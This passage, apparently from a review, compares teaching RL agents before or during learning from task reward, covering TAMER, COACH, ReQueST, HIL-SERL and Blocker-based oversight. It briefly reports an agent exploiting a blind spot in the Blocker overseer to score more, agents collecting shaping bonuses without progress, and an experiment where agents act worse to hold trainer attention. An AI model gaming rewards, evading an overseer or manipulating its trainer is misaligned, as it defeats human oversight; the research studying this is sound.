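Responding quickly to the trainer conflicts with keeping the learned policy. To respond fully, the agent has to follow Ĥ. But after only two key presses, Ĥ contains very little information, and an agent that follows it abandons everything it learned in the previous 20 episodes. A trainer who wanted to correct an early turn would then see a car that can no longer take a run-up. If the agent keeps following Q instead, the trainer sees the learned policy but, like Judah's frustrated users, presses keys with no visible effect.

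Knox and Stone compromise by starting with the policy the agent has learned from task reward and increasing the influence of Ĥ as the trainer gives more feedback. The fixed decay of β used in the sequential experiments could not do this, because it would leave a trainer who stepped in after 200 episodes with almost no influence.

How steadily the agent behaves also depends on how Ĥ influences it. Under control sharing with β = 0.5, the agent chooses between two policies with equal probability at each step, so the car might accelerate left, then right, then left again in under half a second. A trainer who presses a key then is judging a mixture of good and bad actions. Action biasing is less prone to this because the agent always ranks its actions by one combined score, although that score still changes as Q, Ĥ and β change.

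### The eligibility module

Knox and Stone adapted the eligibility traces of SARSA(λ) into an "eligibility module" that decides how much influence Ĥ should have. The module's traces record where the trainer has been teaching, rather than where the agent has been.

The module describes the current state and action by a list of features f, each between 0 and 1. In mountain car, each feature is largest at one combination of position and velocity and falls off smoothly around it, so nearby situations share features. For every feature the module also keeps a trace e between 0 and 1. At each time step while the trainer has training switched on, every trace rises in proportion to its feature:

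e ← min(1, e + a·f)

where a is a constant that Knox and Stone set to 0.2. At each step while training is off, the module multiplies every trace by a number slightly below 1. In both cases, the influence weight for the current step is

β = c(e·f)/‖f‖₁

Here e·f is the sum of each trace times its feature, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features. The fraction is a weighted average of the traces, so β lies between 0 and its maximum value, c.

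Suppose there are four features and c = 100. The trainer has taught a lot in situations covered by the first feature, somewhat less in those covered by the second, and not at all elsewhere, so e = (1, 0.5, 0, 0). If the car is in a situation with f = (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), then e·f = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The features add up to 1, so β = 90. If instead f = (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5), then e·f = 0.05 and β = 5.

Under action biasing, a difference of 1 in Ĥ can therefore outweigh a difference of 90 time steps in Q in the first situation, but only 5 in the second. For control sharing in mountain car, c is 2 and the same traces give β = 1.8 and β = 0.1, so the agent follows Ĥ for every decision in the first situation and for one in ten in the second. Because control sharing needs a single probability before the agent picks an action, the features it uses describe only the state.

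The influence of Ĥ builds up quickly wherever the trainer is teaching. If all the traces start at 0, one training step with f = (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) raises them to (0.16, 0.04, 0, 0) and β to 13.6. After seven such steps β is 85.6. Seven steps take about a second in mountain car, but because the car moves, they would be spread over several visits to the region.

An agent can keep following its learned policy even when β is high. Under action biasing, if Ĥ is still the same for every action, the bias adds the same amount to each action's value, so Q still determines the choice. Control sharing preserves the learned policy less well, because the agent acts arbitrarily whenever it uses an uninformed Ĥ to choose.

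The influence fades much more slowly than it builds. In an earlier version of the module, which Knox and colleagues used in 2011, the traces shrank by 0.02% per time step without feedback. At that rate β falls to about a tenth of its value in 100 episodes, so the 90 in the example would become 9. The agent eventually depends on task reward alone, as Knox and Stone required, but a trainer who comes back can raise β again. The traces rose only when the trainer gave a signal in the 2011 version, but in the 2012 version they rise whenever training is on, so even a silent trainer increases the influence of Ĥ.

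Knox and Stone chose the rule because it meets their requirements, and they doubt that anyone could prove such a rule correct without fragile assumptions about the trainer. They also say that the sequential techniques would be too brittle for simultaneous learning without it. That is plausible, but they compared their agents only with SARSA(λ), so the experiments do not separate the module's benefit from the feedback's.

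### Starting to teach at different times

The 2011 test was the larger of the two. Two of the researchers trained mountain-car agents for ten episodes each, starting immediately or after the agent had learned alone for 20 or 60 episodes. Each researcher taught ten agents for every combination of starting time and technique (action biasing or reward shaping), for a total of 120 sessions. Each run lasted 500 episodes.

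With action biasing, the agents did significantly better than SARSA(λ) for all three starting times of the teaching, both over the whole run and over the last 100 episodes. Their average reward per episode was about −98 when teaching began at once, −102 when it began after 20 episodes and −104 after 60. Part of this advantage came from luck with starting positions. After Knox and colleagues corrected for it, the advantage in total reward was no longer clear for the agents that had learned alone for 60 episodes.

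Reward shaping also helped while the trainer was teaching, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the teaching ended and took about 100 more to recover. Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the updates sum predicted approval over future steps. A technique can therefore look good to the trainer throughout the teaching and still fail afterward.

A trainer who starts after 20 episodes may be just as effective as one who starts at once, but have a worse average because they missed the period when the agent was at its worst. The difference of 4 points per episode adds up to 2,000 time steps over 500 episodes. If each of the first 20 episodes took 100 steps longer without a trainer, those episodes would account for the whole difference.

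In 2012, Knox and Stone replaced reward shaping with control sharing and added the cart pole task. They chose the later starting times so that SARSA(λ) would already have a much improved but still flawed policy.

| Task | Length of run | Teaching from the first episode | Teaching after learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 500 episodes | 16 episodes | 12 episodes, after 20 alone |
| Cart pole | 150 episodes | 12 episodes | 8 episodes, after 25 alone |

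One author did all the training, with three runs for each combination of task, technique and starting time. Knox and Stone judged informally that a trainer needed fewer episodes with agents that already had some experience.

Action biasing and control sharing both earned more reward than SARSA(λ) on both tasks. The weakest result, relative to its standard error, was control sharing on cart pole with the later start, where the agents still earned almost twice as much as SARSA(λ). Knox and Stone say the sample is too small to show statistical significance. As in 2011, teaching from the beginning earned more over the whole run than teaching later.

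### Is the earlier learning worth keeping?

If early teaching works best, a trainer who finds a mediocre agent after 20 episodes might do better to erase it and start again. Knox and Stone tested this without running any new agents. An agent that starts from scratch after 20 episodes is equivalent to one that a trainer taught from the first episode but that stopped 20 episodes early. In mountain car, they therefore compared two averages:

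- for agents with teaching from the beginning, the reward in episodes 1 to 480
- for agents with 20 episodes of prior learning, the reward in episodes 21 to 500

Both averages cover 480 episodes and start when the teaching starts. The cart pole averages leave out 25 episodes in the same way and cover the remaining 125. In the four comparisons, two techniques on each of two tasks, the agents with prior learning did better in three and about equally well in the fourth, although they had received four fewer episodes of teaching. The trainer had apparently kept what was useful in the learned policy and improved on it.

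Knox and Stone write that these results "conclusively show" the benefit of teaching after some learning from task reward, which is too strong a claim for this sample. Each comparison sets three agents against three others. If prior learning made no difference, all three agents with it would still beat all three without it one time in 20. If each of the four comparisons were equally likely to go either way, three or more would favour prior learning 31% of the time. The only trainer was also an author and almost certainly knew which agents had learned alone first. Just before making this claim, Knox and Stone compared the same runs with SARSA(λ) and said that the sample was too small for significance.

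Still, the conclusion is probably right. The agent learns something about the task in twenty episodes, and it would be surprising if teaching usually destroyed that information. The 2011 averages, which come from many more sessions, are consistent with this.

The comparison is also too narrow to show which schedule is better, because both groups of agents learned simultaneously and the averages leave out any losses during the first 20 or 25 episodes. Trainers should probably keep an agent that is already partly trained, but those available from the start have no reason to wait to start teaching.

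Knox and Stone did not compare the two schedules quantitatively, so their conclusion that neither is strictly better rests on what each makes possible. With simultaneous learning, a trainer can improve an agent when it is too late to teach first. With sequential learning, the teaching can come before any high-stakes attempts. This argument doesn't depend on the results of the twelve runs on each task, but it also doesn't show which schedule would perform better when both are available. To find out, researchers would have to give both schedules the same trainers and the same amount of teaching time, and decide whether an episode of low-stakes practice counts as much as an episode of the real task.

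### Simultaneous teaching with neural networks

Later researchers combined the two signals in larger models. DQN-TAMER is close to simultaneous action biasing, since the agent learns Q and Ĥ during the same episodes. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested how the method copes with unreliable trainers by using a feedback program that imitated some human limitations. The program's feedback was only positive or negative, arrived up to two steps late, was sometimes missing, and in some tests stopped permanently after 30 episodes. The tasks were a maze on an 8 by 8 grid and a taxi problem, in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination.

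The experiments compared DQN-TAMER with three alternatives: a DQN, which learns Q from task reward with a neural network; a DQN with the feedback added to its reward; and Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER. Adding feedback to the reward helped when the feedback arrived immediately, but when it was delayed, this method did no better than a DQN without feedback. DQN-TAMER did best over 30 runs, even though it assumed the wrong distribution of delays. After the feedback stopped, Deep TAMER stagnated while DQN-TAMER continued to improve from task reward. However, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes the improvement over the DQN and Deep TAMER as slight.

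Arakawa and colleagues also had a person train a small robot car to navigate a physical maze. A camera filmed the person's face, and a program counted a happy expression as approval and expressions such as anger or disgust as disapproval. The program misread about 15% of the expressions, but the car still learned the route. The method can therefore work with a real person and noisy signals, but the experiment had no comparison, so it's unclear how much the feedback contributed.

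DQN-TAMER lacks one of the main advantages of simultaneous learning, the trainer's ability to step in at any time. It multiplies the weight on Ĥ by 0.9999 at every time step, whether or not anyone is teaching, so less than 1% of the weight remains after 50,000 steps. A trainer who steps in then can still change Ĥ, but Ĥ has little effect on the agent's behaviour. The method suits a person who teaches from the start and then leaves. Letting the trainer come back later would require something like the eligibility module.

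In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) used parts of both schedules to train agents on two Atari games, Bowling and Skiing. Learning from the score is hard in both. In Skiing, for example, the agent learns how many gates it has passed only at the end. A person first watched recordings of random play and marked actions and situations as good or bad, giving 500 marks for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing. The agent then began to learn from the game's reward, and the person marked new recordings every 30 episodes. People could watch the recordings in slow motion, so they didn't have to react in a fraction of a second, but they had to wait longer to see any effect from their marks.

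Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the marks. It had several output branches trained on different samples of the marks, and they used a prediction only when the branches agreed well enough. The agent then received a bonus of 0.2 for an action the network judged best and 0.1 for reaching a situation it judged good. This is reward shaping with constant weights, which goes against both Knox and Stone's rule against changing the updates and their requirement that the influence of feedback should fade. Xiao and colleagues had to add a penalty for moments when the screen image barely changed, to keep the agent from collecting bonuses without making progress.

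In Bowling, the agents averaged 187 points, 21% more than a human expert, while a DQN variant that learned from the score alone averaged 70.5. In Skiing, they matched the expert. But Deep TAMER had already averaged about 180 in Bowling without using the score, so combining the two signals added little there. Skiing is better evidence for combining them, because the agents did better than a policy that only followed the network's predictions.

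Xiao and colleagues then ran further tests on Bowling, reusing the marks they had already collected to save people's time. They trained the feedback network before the agent began learning from the score, which makes the schedule sequential. The agent still beat the human expert, so in this game feedback did not have to arrive during the agent's own learning. However, many of the reused marks came from recordings of earlier agents that were already learning from the score, and a person who had seen only random play could not have given them. These results therefore suggest that it can be enough for people to comment on one agent while it learns and then to reuse their feedback to train others.

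### Adding a learned human reward to task reward

Recent methods often add human feedback to the task reward without having a person present while the agent learns. Pref-GUIDE, from 2025, builds on a method with a live first phase, but Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected all their feedback in advance. People compared 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road vehicle driving to a goal. They chose the better clip in each pair and ticked reasons for their choice, such as a safe distance from obstacles or a smoother path. Nayak and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and froze it. The vehicle then learned from

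task reward + λ × predicted human reward

where λ is a constant that plays the same role as β. The vehicle optimises both rewards together, but the schedule is sequential. Because λ never fades, the feedback is also part of the objective. The task reward covers reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and the human reward expresses how people would like the vehicle to drive.

With λ = 0.2, the vehicle reached the goal without a collision in 77.5% of test runs, compared with 67.5% for one that learned from task reward alone. But the result depended heavily on how Nayak and colleagues had trained the reward model. In a separate test, they used a simpler reward model, trained on people's choices without the reasons and without a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards, and the success rate at the same λ was only 65%. Three people also judged pairs of paths without knowing which policy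 had produced them. They preferred the paths from this version about 33% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 23% with λ = 0.2, so giving more weight to the predicted preferences made the paths less popular. Adding the penalty alone raised the preference rate for λ = 0.2 to 82%.

Nayak and colleagues discovered the simpler model's weakness by testing the finished policies. A person still giving feedback while the vehicle was learning could have seen the paths getting worse and rated them lower.

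## Whether the costly part is the trials, the reward or the teacher

Keeping a person at hand throughout training costs that person's time, and whether this is worth paying for depends on what else the training costs. Three costs matter:

- acting in the real environment, where an agent can break plates, damage itself or hurt someone
- measuring the task reward, which may take an inspection or a laboratory test after every attempt
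- the teacher's time

Knox and Stone recommended teaching first when the reward is hard to simulate and the trials are costly, which combines two problems that are better considered separately. Teaching first saves real trials only if the trainer can teach in a simulator or on hypothetical behaviour, because watching the real robot uses real trials. But an agent that learns from approval alone doesn't use the task reward, so the designer doesn't have to measure it during teaching, even on the real robot. For example, if a robot mixes paint and a laboratory needs a day to test each batch, a trainer can spend an afternoon correcting how the robot pours and stirs without sending anything to the laboratory.

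### A break-even rule

The following rule is an illustration worked out for this comparison, not a result from the literature. Suppose the teaching takes n episodes under either schedule. An episode costs c in simulation and C in reality, including the cost of measuring the reward. A simultaneous agent needs task reward from the start, so its teaching episodes cost nC. Teaching first costs only nc. However, an agent taught first has learned nothing from task reward by the time the teaching ends, so it may need m extra real episodes to catch up. Teaching first is cheaper if

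nc + mC < nC, or m/n < 1 − c/C

In mountain car, Knox and Stone's trainer taught for 16 episodes when teaching began immediately. With n = 16, c = 1 and C = 50, m must be below 15.68, so the agent can need at most 15 extra episodes. If a simulated episode costs half as much as a real one, m must be below 8. Knox and Stone left the teaching episodes out of their sequential agents' scores, which amounts to setting c to 0.

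The ratio of one half also applies to a robot without a simulator if measuring the reward costs as much as running the trial. Teaching on the real robot without measuring the reward then halves the cost of each episode.

The rule assumes that both schedules need the same amount of teaching and that all real episodes cost the same. The second assumption understates the benefit of teaching first, because the extra episodes come after the teaching, when the agent should make fewer dangerous mistakes. If they cost 10 each instead of 50, teaching first would still cost less overall with up to 78 of them. But the rule also leaves out the cost of building the simulator. With c = 1 and C = 50, teaching first saves at most 16 × 49 = 784, so a simulator that costs more than that is not worth building for one robot.

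The rule also applies only if the simulator can't produce the task reward. If it can, the agent can learn under either schedule in simulation, and the need to limit real episodes no longer favours one of them. The hardest number to estimate is m. If the simulator models friction inaccurately, the agent may learn movements that fail on the real robot, and m could then be larger than n.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

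Where no simulator exists, an agent may be able to learn one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which does this. A neural network first learns from recorded behaviour to predict what happens after each action. ReQueST uses this network to generate imaginary episodes, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels.

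ReQueST composes four kinds of episode: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those the reward model rates very highly, those it rates very low, and those unlike anything the user has already labelled. The highly rated episodes let the user catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly rewards, and the low-rated ones supply examples of danger. When the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent acts in the real environment, using the two models to plan.

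In ReQueST, the reward model replaces task reward, so the feedback defines the objective and doesn't just guide the agent. The method is still relevant to the choice of schedule because all the teaching comes before the agent acts.

In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal in a square area and avoid a trap. It started near the goal in training, but in the opposite corner, near the trap, in the final test. The ReQueST reward model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with agents whose users had judged only real behaviour from the training environment. Those users never saw the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The experiment was designed to produce this difference, and the users were programs with access to the correct labels. The result shows that imaginary episodes can cover dangers that real practice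 would miss, but not how often that matters. ReQueST also did better than the alternatives in a car-racing game with the same starting conditions in training and testing.

Reddy and colleagues collected the recorded behaviour through random exploration, which can itself be dangerous. They suggest using safe expert demonstrations instead, or reusing the results of exploration for many later tasks that share the same simulator.

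Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with real people. Their agent collected apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each and tried not to fall. The researchers built the learned simulator from these 160 hours of play. Contractors then spent only another 10 hours judging clips the simulator generated, drawing a curve with the mouse for each clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment.

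The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Removing the recordings with these mistakes did not significantly change the finished agent's safety.

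ReQueST therefore avoided at least 600 falls for 170 hours of work, or at most 17 minutes of someone's time per fall. That is little time if each fall would destroy a robot, but a lot for a character in a game. About 94% of the time went into the simulator, and the break-even rule leaves that part out. The agent stopped learning when it entered the real arena. A sequential schedule would let it keep learning there from task reward and perhaps learn to get the third apple, at the risk of some falls.

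Rahtz and colleagues say it is hard to know how much data a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need. They also say the method depends on people being able to explore safely, which few could do with a helicopter, and to recognise danger when they see it. There should also be states that are visibly close to danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until its gripper opens, so a person watching has little to warn it about beforehand.

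### Blocking dangerous actions during learning

Simulation is least reliable for tasks that involve people, because it is hard to predict how a person will react to an AI system. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that safety also matters most in these tasks. They tried letting the agent learn in its real environment instead, while a person guarded it.

They tested this on three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the researcher and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The agent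 learned from the game's own reward throughout, so this is a form of simultaneous learning.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 deaths per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker had worked in that game for 16 million frames, until the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. Exploiting such gaps could raise the agent's score, because dying at the right moment let it replay the easy first level for more points. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the overseer's labels, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

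In Pong, an agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them learned to avoid most of them but never stopped entirely, apparently because it forgot the danger when it had not met it for a while. Teaching an agent about a danger and then training it on the task reward alone may therefore not be enough. The agent may need continued protection, which the Blocker can provide without a person. The Blocker also worked on other Pong agents.

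Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the overseer's time:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the Blocker

For Pong this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A new agent attempts a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, but an agent that has learned to avoid them attempts one only about every 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from the trained agent would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must explore many rooms before it has seen every ledge it could fall from, they estimate at least a year. Their method therefore prevents a great deal of harm when catastrophes are simple and frequent early on, but takes far too much of the teacher's time when they are rare.

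The overseer also has to be quick enough. It's possible to slow down a game, but not a car on a motorway.

### Correcting robots while they learn

Robot arms often move slowly enough for a person to step in. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that relies on this. An operator first spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure. These are used to train a classifier that detects from camera images whether the robot has finished the task, and its output provides the task reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot next practises on the real task, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. The robot learns Q from its own attempts and from the corrections.

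A correction gives the robot more information than a press of a disapproval key, because it also shows what to do instead. But a correction takes more skill to give. Luo and colleagues warn operators against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, since these make its estimates of Q too high, especially early in training.

They trained robots on twelve tasks or parts of tasks, including fitting a memory card into a computer and assembling shelves. Every final policy succeeded in all 100 test trials. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for fitting a timing belt, which took 6 hours. Policies trained only to imitate people, with a similar or larger amount of human data, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average.

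Luo and colleagues also tested whether more teaching beforehand could replace the corrections. They gave the robot 200 demonstrations and then let it learn from task reward without further help.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with 200 demonstrations and no corrections | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 hours | 48% | 100% |
| Car dashboard assembly | 2 hours | 0% | 100% |
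| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 100% | 100% |

This comes close to a direct comparison of teaching before and during learning on real robots. The corrections clearly helped on the two assembly tasks, probably because they covered situations that the demonstrations had missed. But the comparison did not hold the operator's time constant, and the operator taught by showing actions, so the result may not carry over to teaching by approval and disapproval.

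Teaching beforehand was enough for pan flipping, which is over too quickly for corrections to be useful. Luo and colleagues also taught a robot to knock one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, using 30 demonstrations and no live corrections. It succeeded every time after 1.25 hours of training.

HIL-SERL suits tasks where real trials and the task reward are both easy to obtain. The robot's controller limited the forces it could apply, so even random actions were fairly safe, and the classifier measured success automatically. The main remaining burden was the operator's time, an hour or two of supervision per task. The operator's share of the control fell over the session and eventually reached zero in the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted it, but someone still had to watch in case the robot needed help.

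Later systems try to reduce this burden. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), earlier methods leave the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and produce the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot, and keeps a person only as a safety backstop. It also describes RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the robot can learn from the operator's disapproval even if the correction is poor.

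Other successors keep a human operator involved in training. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five tasks on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations, continues with live corrections, and measures both how much the operator intervenes and how often the robot succeeds alone. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions systems that use corrections to fine-tune large pre-trained models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It criticizes these systems for using reinforcement learning to teach the robot the whole task, when the robot could learn the separate stages in different ways. If reinforcement learning covered only the difficult stage, the operator might have less to supervise.

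### Spending a limited amount of advice

HIL-SERL operators decide for themselves when to step in. In work on action advising, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied when a teacher should step in if it can give only a fixed amount of advice. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) states the problem formally. At each step the teacher either names an action for the student or stays silent, and the total advice can't exceed a budget B.

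*Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two simple strategies. In early advising, the teacher advises in every state until the budget runs out. In importance advising, it advises only in states where the choice of action matters enough, commonly measured by the gap between the teacher's Q-values for the best and worst actions. With a threshold of 10, the teacher would not advise if these values were −100 and −103, but would if they were −100 and −140.

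Importance advising can leave part of the budget for important states that come later, whereas early advising is based on the idea that earlier states usually matter more. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains why that idea should hold for neural networks. A Q-learning agent updates its estimates towards targets that depend on its other estimates, so the targets keep moving early in training. Good advice leads the agent to rewards sooner, and experience that contains rewards makes the targets more stable.

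This agrees with Knox and Stone's finding that teaching from the first episode earned more reward than teaching later. It doesn't support finishing the teaching before the first episode. If early advice helps by leading the student to task reward, the student has to be learning from that reward when it receives the advice. An agent that follows the same advice in a simulator without task reward would miss this benefit.

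The teachers in this research are usually programs, and limiting the number of pieces of advice is different from limiting a person's time. A teacher using importance advising has to look at every state and decide whether to speak. This is trivial for a program, but it may be most of the work for a person. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes later work in which the student can also ask for advice, or reuse advice it has already received. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a method in which the agent asks a person for help early in learning, and only when its Q-values disagree.

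A person who waits to be asked can do other work, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. Saunders and colleagues therefore require that a system for calling an overseer never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is much harder than asking at useful moments.

### Why people often come last in robotics

Robot developers who train in simulation before involving people can run trials easily and get the task reward from the simulator, so their scarce resource is people. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers 20 studies of robots that work with people, and cites five that trained the robot on its task before collecting feedback. The review lists ten of the 20 as pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

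Pre-training saves those few people's time and keeps them away from the robot while its behaviour is most dangerous. Some developers also use simulated human feedback in the early stages, so real people are needed only for the final adjustments.

Often the feedback is also part of the objective. A robot can learn in simulation to cross a factory floor without hitting anyone, but only the workers can tell it how close it can pass before they feel unsafe. This feedback is easier to give once the robot can cross the floor.

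The same order can waste people's time if they are supposed to teach the robot about rare accidents. A well-trained robot seldom comes close to one, so an overseer would face a long wait, like the 110 days that Saunders and colleagues calculated for Pong. Workers can judge how closely the robot passes them each time it crosses the factory floor, so a few hours of feedback may be enough. But to teach it what to do when someone trips in front of it, developers would have to stage a fall or have people judge imaginary examples, as in ReQueST.

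## Whether early feedback still fits the agent's later behaviour

Feedback given before the agent starts learning from task reward may not stay valid, even where teaching first takes the least effort. The trainer can only judge what the agent does at that point, and the agent may behave very differently later. In mountain car, a trainer might approve when a beginner agent backs a short way up the left hill. Once the agent can take a full run-up, stopping that early is a mistake, but Ĥ still predicts approval for it. The agent may also reach positions and speeds that it never reached during the teaching, where Ĥ's predictions are only guesses based on the situations the trainer saw.

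A trainer who is still giving feedback can correct both kinds of error. But the agent's behaviour then affects the trainer's feedback, which can cause problems if the trainer's approval is part of the objective.

### People judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour

TAMER assumes that a trainer's judgement depends on the state and action, not on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved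 a slider between punishment and reward, which the researchers coded from −50 to 50.

The dog followed a program and did not learn. For the first two episodes it behaved badly, acceptably (by taking the detour) or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third episode every dog took the detour, so the first step was the same for everyone and only the dog's history differed. Participants gave this step an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the others.

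MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which reinforcement learning researchers define as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward, by the trainer's standards, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by how likely the current policy is to choose each one. The advantage is positive if an action is better than the agent's average in that state.

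Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. For a dog that always crosses the green squares, V is 0 and the detour has an advantage of +6. If the dog takes the detour half the time and crosses the green squares otherwise, V is 3 and the detour's advantage falls to +3. The advantage is 0 for a dog that always takes the detour and −4 for one that always takes the shortest route. A trainer who gives feedback this way praises an improvement, gradually stops praising it as it becomes a habit, and criticises it once the dog can do better.

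The participants' ratings only partly fit this pattern. A dog that kept taking the detour should have received a rating of about 0, but it received the lowest average of the three. Perhaps people were impatient with a dog that didn't improve. The experiment shows that an agent's history can turn approval of an action into disapproval, but it doesn't show that people's feedback equals the advantage.

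### COACH: using each judgement once

MacGlashan and colleagues built the idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). A COACH agent takes action a in state s with probability π(s, a), which depends on a list of adjustable parameters θ. When the trainer gives feedback f on an action, the agent changes the parameters:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of the action fastest, and α is the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent taking likely actions more often and so getting more feedback on them. If f equals the advantage, the rule is a standard method for increasing expected reward, and it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no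 small change can improve.

COACH uses each judgement to adjust the policy the trainer was watching, then discards it. TAMER keeps the judgement as a training example for Ĥ. According to Zhang and colleagues, TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy.

One of the researchers tested COACH by using it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds from noisy camera images. COACH credited feedback to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, in decreasing amounts, to the actions before that. The trainer could give +1, −1 or +4. For +1 and −1, the credit halved with about every half second further back, but for +4 it took nearly four minutes to halve, so a single +4 could reward a long sequence of actions.

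The robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes with COACH. With TAMER, it learned three simple behaviours but failed at two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the forgetting separately. Using TAMER, they taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, with many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

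In a hypothetical case, the rapid rewards might bring Ĥ for staying to 10, while Ĥ for moving forward is 3. TAMER treats a single reward of 1 as the target value for staying, so the regression lowers Ĥ for staying, possibly below 3. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

These trials favour COACH somewhat, because the trainer was an author and used strategies that COACH supports and TAMER does not. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared a version of COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a 10 by 10 grid, with three kinds of feedback. COACH and Q-learning maximised reward with all three. TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback, although it had done well with it in earlier experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues.

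If trainers judge actions by their advantage, a finished Ĥ can rank actions wrongly even though the trainer never made a mistake. At any one moment, advantages rank the actions in a state correctly because they all subtract the same V(s). But the trainer may judge different actions at different stages. Suppose the trainer praises the detour early, when its advantage is +6. Later the dog takes the shortest route nine times in ten and the detour otherwise, so V is 9.6 and the shortest route has an advantage of only +0.4. An Ĥ that learned about the detour from the early session and the shortest route from the later one would prefer the detour.

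Knox and Stone's finished Ĥ functions improved learning in mountain car and cart pole despite this problem. In those tasks, an action that is bad near the start of training is usually still bad at the end. The problem should matter more in tasks where trainers have to accept crude behaviour at first and refine it later.

COACH avoids the problem, but it needs a person to watch the current policy, and it learns no Ĥ that the agent could use after the person leaves. A designer could still train a policy with COACH first and use it as the starting point for learning from task reward. MacGlashan and colleagues believed that adding task reward to COACH would be straightforward, but they didn't try it.

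### How trainers respond to a misbehaving agent

An agent's behaviour may also affect how often people give feedback. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because the agent no longer needs it or the trainer is tired. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether an agent could keep its trainer's attention by behaving worse.

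University students taught TAMER agents to play Tetris under one of three conditions. Some agents always made the move with the highest Ĥ. Others chose worse moves when their trainer's recent feedback became less frequent. A third group also chose worse moves, but each agent followed the feedback record of another agent's trainer, so its worse moves were not a response to its own trainer.

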